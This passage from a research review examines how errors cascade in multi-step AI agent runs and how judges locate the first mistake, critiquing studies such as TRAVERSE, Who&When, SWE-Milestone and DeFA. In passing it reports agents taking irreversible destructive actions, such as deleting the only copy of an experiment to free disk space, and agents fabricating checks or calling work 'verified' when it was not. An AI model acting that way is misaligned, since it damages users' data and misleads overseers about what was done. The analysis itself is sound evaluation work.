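| Average length of a burst | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Chance of 30 steps without an error | 40% | 20% |
| Same chance if errors were independent | 23% | 3% |

The chance of an error-free run depends only on a, because stickiness affects only what happens after the first mistake. If software agents were no more likely to err after a wrong step than after a correct one, the share of wrong steps would fall from 4.8% to 3.0%, but the chance of 30 steps without a mistake would still be 40%.

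Researchers could also test the model's prediction that, two steps after an error in a software run, the chance of another error should be 0.404 × 0.404 + 0.596 × 0.030, or about 18%. The real figure would be higher if a false belief stayed in the agent's notes through several correct steps and then caused another error, as can happen. The short bursts in the table therefore don't mean that the effects of a mistake last only one or two steps.

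### Whether the first error causes the second

A high stickiness ratio can arise even when no error causes another, because some runs are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at every step in 92% of its runs and a 50% chance in the other 8%, and no error affects any other. If the steps from all these runs are pooled, the next step is wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 41% of the time after a wrong one. These are almost exactly the rates for software engineering, but within each run the stickiness ratio is 1. The hard runs produce 81% of the wrong steps, so a wrong step is mostly a sign that the run is hard. Real runs won't divide so neatly, but differences between them could still produce the whole measured ratio.

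Differences between tasks have caused a similar problem in research on predicting which runs will fail. Researchers usually score predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one, with 0.5 for guessing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns every run its task's failure rate scores 0.900 over all 20 runs, but 0.500 among runs of the same task, because it gives them all the same risk.

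The pattern was the same on 80,036 runs of a coding agent. A predictor that used only how often a given model failed a given task scored 0.945 overall, but 0.500 among runs of the same model on the same task. Predictors that used the first five turns scored 0.686 overall, but only 0.543 within the same model and task. That within-task score rose to 0.653 after 20 turns. In a second collection, of 67,074 runs, the score within a task stayed at about 0.50 throughout the first 20 turns.

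Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' results show that difficulty can dominate a pooled figure, but they concern the failure of whole runs, so they do not show how much of the stickiness ratio comes from difficulty. Rahman and colleagues' ratios pool runs by many models on many tasks. Calculating the ratio separately for repeated runs of one model on one task would remove much of this problem, though even those runs can differ, for example if a website is slow during one of them.

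The rule for labelling steps matters just as much. Suppose an agent chooses a bad plan at step 11 of a 30-step run and then carries it out faultlessly. Someone who judges the steps against the task will mark steps 11 to 30 as wrong, so every step after the first error also counts as an error. If each step is instead judged against the state it started from, only step 11 is wrong. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse data, counts an answer as a "cascade error" if it is reasonable in itself but uses an earlier wrong result. Such a rule makes part of the link between errors true by definition.

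Rahman and colleagues' rule avoids some of this. A step counts as an error only if it is a decision that changes something, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and leads away from every path that could still solve the task. So if an agent follows a bad plan and sees no sign of trouble, the later steps should not count as errors. But the last condition is hard to apply once an earlier error has closed off every path. The rule can also split one burst of errors into two. A step that only reads a file cannot count as an error, so an agent that looks something up between two bad edits will appear to have had two separate bursts.

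The published checks on the labels do not settle this. Annotators agreed well on whether a run contained a mistake (kappa 0.77) and on which step contained the first one (kappa 0.73). But the stickiness ratio depends mainly on the labels after the first mistake, and Rahman and colleagues report no agreement figure for those. Their paper is also an unfinished draft, with placeholders for some results.

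*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of one step on the next. It uses data from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Lee counted a tool call as "off-path" if half or fewer of the successful runs at that task had used the tool. The analysis covered cases where the same model had both succeeded and failed at the same task, and compared calls only within the same run, so hard tasks and bad runs could not produce the result by themselves.

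An off-path call raised the chance that the next call would be off-path by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. In one task, GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone in a software project from a data file. A successful run took six steps. In a failed run, the model made the same first five choices but then switched to a different tool for fetching web pages. It made 32 more off-path calls after that and never wrote the file it needed.

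The persistence Lee found isn't necessarily harmful. Off-path calls can be reasonable, and they clustered almost as strongly in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7). Some clustering would occur even if no call influenced the next, since one part of a task may need the same unusual tool several times in a row. When a tool failed, agents also retried it immediately in about 47% of cases, and retrying an off-path tool adds a second off-path call. Lee describes the results as causal but acknowledges that some unmeasured difference between runs could affect both the choice of tools and success.

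Lee also found that successful and failed runs used similar tools through the first half and diverged only later, and concluded that agents drift gradually instead of failing because of one early mistake. But the measure records only the names of the tools. An agent that reads the wrong date at step 2 may use the usual tools for another 20 steps, and its run will look normal until the wrong date leads it to use different tools.

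### Accuracy early and late in a run

If each mistake makes others more likely, accuracy should fall during a run. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reports such a fall across nine models tested on four artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances and following a hidden chain of links. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step was 0.58 in the first third and 0.44 in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard.

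Unlike the hazard, average accuracy includes runs that have already gone wrong. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 3% and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Over 30 steps, its average accuracy will fall from 85% in the first third to 46% in the last. Something similar probably happened in Mittal's tasks. In one, the agent makes a series of edits to a short piece of text, and a single wrong edit spoils every later result. Mittal also found that agents rarely recovered after a first error, which typically came about a third of the way through.

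The study also calls for caution because it has only one author and its models are mostly small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Its forecasts don't follow from its own figures. It reports an average accuracy of 0.61 per step and predicts 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

Mittal's other main result is that giving agents a shortened history and a summary of the current state made success fall faster as tasks grew longer. In the running-sum task, by contrast, deleting old turns improved accuracy. Removing history removes old mistakes, but it can also remove information the agent still needs. The running-sum models, unlike Mittal's agents, needed only the latest total from their history.

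Differences between tasks can also distort comparisons between early and late steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examined how often an error in a model's written reasoning carried through to its answer. Overall, 33.5% of early errors and 22.5% of late ones did, which suggests that late errors do less damage because fewer steps remain. But among errors with three or four steps still to go, late errors carried through slightly more often than early ones, at 30.6% against 29.4%. These late errors tended to come from short chains of reasoning, many of them from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. In that group, errors carried through 38.1% of the time on BBH and only 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

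## Where agent failures start and how they spread

Records of past runs show where agents first went wrong and what followed. The largest set comes from Rahman and colleagues, whose study produced the stickiness ratio. They examined 2,518 runs, made up of the software engineering and computer-use runs described earlier and another 102 in which agents analysed biological data. The software and computer-use agents ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer agents may fail differently.

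### Root and inherited faults

Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. For software and computer use, the researchers also had labels for all the remaining steps, based on the data sets the runs came from. They then gave each run, with its mistakes marked, to a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sorted 6,967 mistakes into ten families and classified each as a root fault or a result of an earlier mistake.

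A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, repeated the sorting. Agreement between the two models, measured by kappa, was 0.66 for the family and 0.64 for the choice between root and inherited. It was only 0.30 for the 88 narrower categories, so the researchers drew no conclusions from those. Both models come from Google and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right.

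| Family | Typical mistake | Share of all mistakes | Share of the family that were root faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A command the system rejects | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | A strategy that cannot work | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | A false assumption about the code | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | Assuming that a program is installed | 6.9% | 75% |
| Judging its own progress | Seeing trouble but not changing approach | 4.3% | 19% |
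| Memory | Losing information from earlier in the run | 1.2% | 74% |
| Four other families | Stopping before the work is finished | 7.7% | about 54% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that action faults are mostly symptoms, and that failures start with false beliefs and assumptions. The percentages support the first claim better than the second. Only 35% of action faults are root faults, but action faults are so common that this is still about 1,100, roughly twice the 520 root faults from reasoning. If we count only the first mistake in each run, however, planning and reasoning together account for 46% and action for 24%.

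Nearly 90% of the wrong steps came from computer use, so the table mostly describes agents typing commands into a terminal.

The share of mistakes that were root faults fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 46% in the middle and 39% in the last third. Inherited faults would produce this pattern, but some decline is unavoidable because the first mistake in a run has no earlier mistake to follow from and is always a root fault. The number of root faults may still have risen, since the total number of mistakes rose from each third to the next. If the last third had twice as many mistakes as the first, it would have 78 root faults for every 58 in the first.

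The family percentages imply about 3,160 root faults in the 1,088 software and computer-use runs that had a mistake, an average of nearly three per run. Correcting only the first mistake would therefore have left many agents with others to correct.

### After the first mistake

In 69.5% of the runs with a marked first mistake, the agent never recovered. In 38.5%, it never acknowledged the mistake in its written reasoning, and in 72.6% it kept acting or declared the task finished without a correction. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of all three the "failure signature" of long tasks, but it occurred in only 13.7% of runs. If the three were unrelated, they would occur together about 19% of the time (0.695 × 0.385 × 0.726), so the combination is rarer than chance would predict.

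The agents that missed their mistakes were often the ones that recovered. Software agents overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, while computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. When agents noticed a mistake, they had usually just seen an error message. Without one, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

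Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback. When a software agent breaks something, a failing test exposes the fault and a passing test later confirms the repair, so the agent can fix the code without working out which earlier decision was wrong. A terminal may show that a command failed, but it seldom shows that the whole task is back on course.

Noticing the mistake made almost no difference to recovery within either domain. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they noticed, though these figures presumably leave out some runs, since their overall rate was 72%. Computer-use agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. Pooling the two domains would make noticing look harmful, because most of the agents that noticed were doing computer-use tasks, where few recovered.

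The explanation based on tests is plausible, but the researchers did not check it by removing the tests from some runs. They describe the findings on recovery and on differences between domains as "directional". Their figures also allow a comparison with runs that had no marked mistake:

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a marked mistake | 259 | 829 |
| Share of these that solved the task | 72% | 19% |
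| Runs without a marked mistake | 306 | 1,022 |
| Share of these that solved the task | about 77% | about 52% |

In software engineering, a marked mistake lowered the success rate by only about five percentage points. The tests may have led agents to repair their mistakes, or many of the marked mistakes may have mattered little. In computer use, the gap was about 33 points, which fits the idea that mistakes there do lasting damage. Harder tasks could also produce part of that gap by causing more mistakes and more failures.

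Recovery, as the study measures it, means only that the final result was right, so a recovered run may still have done harm. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the run still passed. A safety review by Gemini 3.1 Pro found 65 unsafe actions. Three quarters of them were irreversible, and 54% were on steps labeled "correct". The two judges disagreed about how many passing runs had taken an irreversible, destructive action, with counts ranging from 3 to 14.

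### Failures without a turning point

About 43% of the runs that failed had no marked mistake at all. Sorting all 2,518 runs by their result and their labels shows how large this group is:

| | Solved the task | Failed the task |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake marked | 343 | about 780 |
| No mistake marked | about 800 | 588 |

A cascade needs a first mistake, so cascades can account for at most the 780 failures in the top row. The other 588 failures occur across different types of work, making up 50% of failures in software engineering, 43% in computer use and 28% in the biological tasks.

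Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up from several weak decisions instead of one wrong one. The labels cannot confirm this, because every step in these runs is labeled correct. Under the study's strict rule for errors, an agent could fail without making one. It might never open the file that contained the answer, which would not count because only a step that changes something can be an error. It might make a reasonable guess that turned out to be false, or run out of steps while making slow progress. The annotators may also have missed some mistakes.

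These causes call for different remedies. If an agent worked sensibly but too slowly, a tool that looks for the first mistake won't find one. More time might help that agent, while one that never looked in the right place might need better instructions or a wider search.

Rahman and colleagues call a failure silent if the last step of the run is labelled correct, and they report that 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs were silent (one figure caption gives 83.5%). Runs without a marked mistake inflate this figure too, because they meet the definition automatically and make up about half of the silent failures. Among failed runs that did contain a marked mistake, roughly 70% to 75% were silent. About 91% of all steps in the two domains were labelled correct, so a correct label on the last step isn't unusual in itself. Still, someone who checks only the end of a failed run will usually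 find nothing wrong there.

### From the origin to the symptom

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents to trace how far errors travelled before they became visible. Eighty-eight of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection in which the agents answer questions by searching the web and using other tools. For each run, Claude looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, then for the symptom, the step where the wrong answer appeared or the run ended. The researchers don't report checking these records against those of human annotators following the same instructions.

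In the Who&When runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median distance from fault to symptom was 67% of the run. In a 100-step run, that would put the fault at about step 18 and the symptom at about step 85. Many of the runs were much shorter, so the median distance was only 5.5 steps, but the mean was 17.9 and the longest was 126.

First mistakes came later in some of the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied. In a benchmark they built from their collection, the median first mistake in computer use was at step 7, in runs with a median length of 24 steps. In software engineering it was at step 14, in runs with a median length of 23. Many software agents therefore worked correctly for more than half of the run before their first mistake. The two studies also used different criteria. Wang and colleagues could trace a failure to a doubtful assumption in an opening plan,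 while Rahman and colleagues marked a mistake only when the agent made a decision that the evidence already contradicted.

Human labels offer a partial check on the early figure. The Who&When collection marks a decisive step in each run, which is the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude chose an origin within one step of it in 52 of the 88 runs. In 37 runs Claude chose an earlier step, usually because the plan or a list of supposed facts already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on.

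Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions by agents that had enough information. Another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent asserted a fact or a check without any basis. Some agents passed a tool a placeholder instead of a real file path or access key, and the tool reported success. Misread or ignored observations accounted for 11%. These took the longest to produce a symptom, with a median of 8.5 steps, compared with 5 for fabrications.

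Sixty-eight runs, the 72% mentioned earlier, contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 41 of them, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. Four responses removed part of the false state, and none removed all of it. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agent ended up in the same loop by a different route.

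The finding that no response worked is partly a result of the method. The researchers studied only failed runs and recorded the fault whose consequences reached the failure, so a fault that an agent had fully repaired would not qualify. In 11 runs, the origin Claude identified came after the step humans had labelled. In most of these, the agents had made a real error, repaired it, and then failed because of a different one. Agents did sometimes repair their mistakes, then, but the study cannot show how often.

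In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by the Magentic-One system, a content filter at the model's provider rejected a request and stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found these crashes by searching the text of all the runs, so the count does not depend on Claude's judgement. Human labelers blamed an agent other than the one in charge for 21 of the 25 failures, usually the one that browsed the web. Those agents may have made mistakes too, but anyone who studied only their steps would miss the reason for the printed answer.

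### Errors that remain in the code

Records of failed runs cannot show how the same agent would have done without its earlier mistakes. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *SWE-Milestone*. They gave agents 98 "milestones" from the history of seven open-source programs. Each milestone is a group of related changes that adds or alters a function of the program, and some milestones depend on others.

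In the continuous version of the test, an agent builds each milestone on the code it has already written. In the independent version, it starts each one from the original developers' code, so its earlier mistakes cannot affect the result. The score combines two measures. Recall is the share of required tests that the agent makes pass, and precision is lower the more working tests it breaks:

recall = fixed / required

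precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that fixes 8 of 10 required tests but breaks 24 others has a recall of 80%, a precision of 27% and a score of 41%.

Leading models scored above 80% on independent milestones, but the best score on continuous milestones was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% when it started from the developers' code and 21.1% when it built on its own earlier code. No agent passed every test on more than 13.4% of the continuous milestones. Those that agents did complete were mostly early milestones that depended on few others.

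In the continuous version, agents kept adding new functions at a fairly steady rate, but their precision levelled off as they broke existing code and did not repair it. Harder tasks later in the sequence do not explain the gap, because agents continued to do well on later milestones in the independent version.

This is stronger evidence of a cascade than a falling root share, since the milestones are the same in both versions and the starting code differs. But an agent in the continuous version also has a much longer history to manage, which can lower accuracy even when the history contains no errors. One broken test can also lower the scores of many later milestones if the agent never repairs it. The drop from over 80% to 38% therefore measures the accumulated damage but gives little indication of how many separate mistakes caused it.

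Deng and colleagues traced what they call error chains in the runs of Claude Opus 4.6. For each test that had once passed and then failed, they recorded at every later milestone whether it still failed, passed again after a repair, or could not run because of other broken code. As the work went on, tests that still failed or could no longer run made up a growing share of these outcomes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the agent's code with the developers' and assigned a cause to each chain. Logic errors, where the agent changed the right part of the program but wrote faulty code, accounted for about 57% of events. The remaining chains began when the agent left out a necessary part or made a change nobody asked for. Logic errors often stopped later tests from running, which can hide further mistakes. These figures cover a single agent and count events in tests, so a bug that breaks fifty tests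 counts far more than a bug that breaks one.

### False claims in research agents

A deep-research agent plans a series of searches, reads the results and writes a report. An early false claim could send all its later searches in the wrong direction. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 100 difficult queries to look for such effects. They chose 75 of the queries because two other research agents had made many errors on them, and altered the other 25 so that no correct answer existed.

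The researchers used software to split each run into single claims and actions. They linked two errors if the later one followed logically from the earlier claim or relied on it. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run. But an open-source agent from Salesforce made more than 40% of its errors in the last third.

Errors that start chains would tend to come early even if early and late errors were equally harmful, because more of the run remains after an early error. The agents also used much less of what they found in later searches, even when those results were more relevant. This may add to the effect, since a correction found late was less likely to influence the report.

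False claims seldom led directly to wrong actions. Between 10% and 15% of the agents' claims had no support in what they had retrieved, but among the five agents whose plans were visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of actions relied on an earlier false claim. Most of the links between errors were therefore probably between one claim and another. Some of those claims may have restated the same falsehood, such as an invented figure that a report repeats but that never affects a search.

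For most of the agents, a wrong answer to a question with a short, definite answer often followed a fabricated claim in an intermediate summary. But some agents made no errors during their research and then invented an answer at the end. Such an error is isolated, like a classifier's wrong label, even though it comes after a long run. The high error rates partly reflect the choice of queries, so they are a poor guide to how often these agents fail on ordinary questions.

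### Whether later agents amplify or correct an error

When agents work in sequence, each may add to the previous agent's errors or correct them. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 chains of two or three agents. The first agent answered a question about one of ten general topics, such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. Each later agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer.

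The researchers divided every answer into single claims and gave it a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means less factual support. They then divided the last agent's score by the first agent's. A result above 1 would mean that the chain had amplified the errors. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, so the result was

0.272 / 0.422 ≈ 0.644

On average, the later agents reduced the unsupported content by about a third, but factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769. This may be because the later agents lost some correct claims while removing or softening doubtful ones.

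The hallucination score combines a claim's similarity to a set of reference facts with a language model's judgement, rather than measuring the share of claims that were false. An agent might therefore lower its score by moving closer to the wording of the reference facts. This also weakens the fall from 0.422 to 0.272 as evidence of correction, but the results don't suggest that errors usually grow as answers pass from one agent to the next.

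The result is compatible with the failures of agent teams that Wang and colleagues studied. A second model can correct a false statement about photosynthesis from its own knowledge, but to find out whether another agent has received a message or whether a file exists, it has to check or trust the first agent. In about a fifth of the failed runs by one type of team, the manager had given the other agents a garbled or incorrect version of the task, and they never saw the original, however carefully they discussed the answer. *Hallucination Cascade* avoided this problem by giving every agent in its chains the original question. Its agents also took no actions, so none could damage something that a later agent needed.

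### Agents and classifiers compared

The studies of agents used different tasks and different definitions of an error, so their percentages are not directly comparable with each other or with error rates for classifiers. They do allow a comparison of how errors behave:

| | Classifier making single judgements | Agent working over many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A single input, often one that resembles another class | Often a plan, decision or assumption. The median was 18% of the way through the Who&When runs, but past the midpoint in software engineering |
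| Visibility | The label is a valid output, so someone has to compare it with the input to find the error | Evidence against the error was present in 72% of the failures Wang and colleagues studied, but agents rarely used it. The last step usually looks correct |
| Dependence | No later judgement uses the label, although a shared cause can produce many similar errors | Later steps can build on the error, and the root share fell from 58% to 39% during a run. About 43% of failed runs had no marked first mistake |
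| Recovery | A person or a second system has to correct the label, and correcting one leaves the others unchanged | The agent can recover during the run. After a first mistake, 72% of software runs and 19% of computer-use runs still solved the task |

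## Finding the first mistake in a failed run

A pass or fail score doesn't show how many root faults a failed run contains. An agent that makes one root fault at step 3 and builds forty steps on it gets the same failing score as an agent that makes six unrelated root faults. One correction might rescue the first run, but the second needs six if each of its faults is enough to ruin the task.

Different patterns of mistakes can produce the same average pass rate. A 50% pass rate on 20-step tasks could come from a 3.4% chance of a fatal mistake at every step, or from one difficult step that goes wrong half the time while the rest never do. To tell these patterns apart, someone has to find where each failed run went wrong.

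### Three different targets

Papers on this problem look for one of three steps, and often use the same words for all of them:

- The first mistake is the earliest wrong step, whether or not it did any harm.
- The origin is the earliest wrong step whose consequences reach the failure.
- The decisive step is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

Suppose an agent has to book a hotel in Lyon for two nights in March.

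| Step | What the agent does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enters the trip in the calendar under May, notices, and moves it to March | First mistake |
| 2 | Writes in its plan, without checking, that the Hotel Bellevue accepts two-night stays | Origin |
| 3 | Chooses the Bellevue because of the plan | |
| 4 | Opens the hotel's page, which states a three-night minimum, and pays a non-refundable deposit for two nights | Decisive step |
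| 5 | Reports that the room is booked | |

The hotel cancels the booking and the run fails. The calendar slip did no harm, because the agent repaired it. The false assumption in step 2 led the agent to the Bellevue. But suppose the agent would have chosen the Bellevue anyway, because it was the cheapest hotel, and would still have overlooked the notice. Then correcting step 4 would prevent the failure, but correcting step 2 would not. If the agent would have read the page more carefully without the assumption, step 2 would be both the origin and the decisive step. We can't tell from the record of the run which is true, because it contains only what the agent did.

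Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal definition of the decisive step. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with step t corrected. Step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

and if several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. The definition keeps the steps before t and adjusts the steps after it "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the calendar slip decisive, since an agent that did everything right from step 1 onwards would have booked a different hotel. The definition separates harmful mistakes from harmless ones only if the agent itself, with its usual weaknesses, carries on after the correction.

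Other papers use the same terms to mean different things. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses "decisive error step" for the earliest incorrect action that contributes to the failure, which is the origin. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses "mistake step" for the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Rahman and colleagues asked their annotators for the first mistake, under a rule that allowed for mistakes in successful runs. But their instructions to model judges counted a step only if it also contributed to a wrong outcome, so a judge could follow the instructions exactly and still disagree with the annotators.

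### Labels written by people

Who&When, the collection Zhang and colleagues built, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents answering questions. In 126 of them, a program assembled the team for the question, and these runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps.

Three experts read the logs and named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. If an agent had failed to find something on the web, for example, an expert had to visit the same pages to check whether the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels, and the group settled those by discussion.

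Nobody reran the agents with the mistakes corrected, so the method assumes that a reader can tell what would have happened after a correction. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts picked the most serious one, which may not be the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome.

When Wang and colleagues had Claude look for the origins of these failures, it chose the same step as the experts in 40 of 88 runs. When it chose an earlier step, the median gap was three steps. Some of the 48 disagreements may be Claude's errors, but many probably arose because Claude was answering a different question from the experts. A careful judge that looks for the origin could therefore score about 50% on Who&When.

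The crashes described in the previous section, which stopped 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, distort the scores further. The labels have to name an agent, so a method that identifies the crash as the cause gets no credit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that investigators who don't check the test equipment can mistake a measurement error for a failure of the model. It describes changing only one of the agent, the harness or the environment to see whether the failure persists. It recommends recording the cause as unresolved if the evidence fits several causes.

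### Whole runs and single steps

A model can do the reading much faster than a person. Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures with GPT-4o:

1. The judge reads the whole run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step.
2. The judge reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
3. The judge decides which half of the run contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

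The table shows the results when the judge was also given the correct answer to the agents' question. Most scores were lower without that answer.

| Procedure | Right agent, short runs | Right agent, Magentic-One | Exact step, short runs | Exact step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole run | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| One step at a time | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
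| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole run was the best way to find the responsible agent, but on short runs it found the exact step less often than random choice. It was better at finding the approximate location, coming within five steps of the labeled step in 43.1% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 33.6% for judging one step at a time.

Judging one step at a time works only if a mistake already looks wrong when the agent makes it. The procedure also ends at the first alarm, so in long runs a false alarm is more likely to stop it before the real mistake. If the judge wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps and the real mistake is at step 14, the judge will reach it in only 0.95¹³, or 51%, of runs. On Magentic-One runs of more than 90 steps, all three procedures found almost none of the labelled steps.

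The two kinds of reading can be combined. One judge read the whole run to name an agent, and another then checked only that agent's steps. Together they found the exact step in 12.3% of Magentic-One runs, compared with 7.9% for checking every step, but they used nearly nine times as much text as a single reading of the whole run.

### Frontier judges on TRAVERSE

Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of their labelled runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE. The judge reads a whole run, decides whether it contains a mistake and, if so, gives the number of the first wrong step. The researchers tested six models:

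| Judge | First mistake found, software | Within three steps, software | First mistake found, computer use | Software runs with a mistake that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 62.1% |
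| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 31.7% |

The median software run with a mistake had 23 steps, so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time. All six judges did better than that, but none found the first mistake in as many as a third of the runs in either domain.

A judge can locate a mistake only in a run that it flags as faulty. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged fewer than a third of the faulty software runs, which explains much of its low score. Among the runs it flagged, it found the right step in 23%, close to GPT-5.5's 27% but below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38%.

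Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges are much better at detecting that a run went wrong than at finding where. They measured detection by F1, which combines precision (here the share of flagged runs that contain a mistake) and recall (the share of faulty runs that the judge flags) using the same formula as the SWE-Milestone score. The best scores were 88.2% for computer use and 69.9% for software. But three quarters of the computer-use runs in TRAVERSE contain a mistake, so a judge that flagged every run would score 85.7%. The same judge would score 67.5% for software. The best models scored only about 2.5 points higher in each domain, which is little evidence of useful detection.

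The results are better on the biological tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 80.0% and flagging every run would score 54.3%. GPT-5.5 also found the exact first mistake in 63.2% of the faulty runs, but there were only 38 of these, with a median length of 9.5 steps. The annotators also saw a language model's suggestions while labeling, which may have drawn their labels towards the answers a model would give.

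### A small model trained to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own judge, Scout, from an open model with 4 billion parameters. They had 2,416 software and computer-use runs with every step labeled correct or incorrect, but no explanations for the labels. They gave the runs and labels to Gemini 3 Flash, had it explain each label, and kept only explanations whose verdicts matched the labels. They then trained Scout to imitate these explanations on 1,904 of the runs.

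It then wrote its own analyses and received a reward for correct verdicts. The choice of reward matters because about nine steps in ten are correct. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout recognises as correct, and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it catches. A judge that approves everything has an R_c of 1 and an R_i of 0, so rewarding the average would give it 0.5 for finding nothing. The researchers multiplied the two shares instead, which gives it zero. On a run with a mistake, the full reward was

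r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0)

If a run has 16 correct steps and 4 incorrect ones, and Scout approves 14 of the correct steps and catches 3 of the incorrect ones, its reward is 0.7 × 0.875 × 0.75 + 0.3, or about 0.76.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger frontier models on 258 runs it had not seen in training, 207 of them from computer use. They report the same result on the biological tasks, although Scout had not trained on any.

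The researchers then used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task. Scout estimated how likely each attempt was to be correct, and the system kept the attempt with the highest probability.

| Selection | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash chooses | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3% | 75.8% |
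| Scout chooses | 90.2% | 78.0% |

On the biological tasks, choosing with Scout raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%. The large gain on Terminal-Bench was measured on only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% in single attempts, only 1.2 points less than with Scout's selection. Selection also requires only a good estimate of whether a run succeeded, so it could improve results even if Scout often picked the wrong step within a failed run.

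### Following the dependencies

A mistake and its visible result may be many steps apart, with correct steps in between. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, describe a method that traces how later steps used earlier ones. A language model does most of the work:

1. It links steps that belong together, such as a request to a tool and the tool's reply, or a step that uses a value and the step that supplied it. The result is a dependency graph, with steps as points and links as arrows.
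2. It lists steps that may have broken a requirement of the task.
3. It traces each suspect back to its sources and forward to its effects, and notes where later steps repeated, worsened or corrected the error.
4. It compares the suspects, asks whether a correct action was possible at each point and whether it would have led to success, and chooses one.

For long runs, the model reads one segment in full together with summaries of the others.

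In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. An agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared the lists and left out *Demon Slayer*, so the count at step 19 was five instead of six. A judge that looked only at step 19 would see a correct count of the wrong list. DeFA followed the links from step 19 back to steps 16 and 12, found that the table contained the missing film, and identified step 16 as the first mistake, as the experts had.

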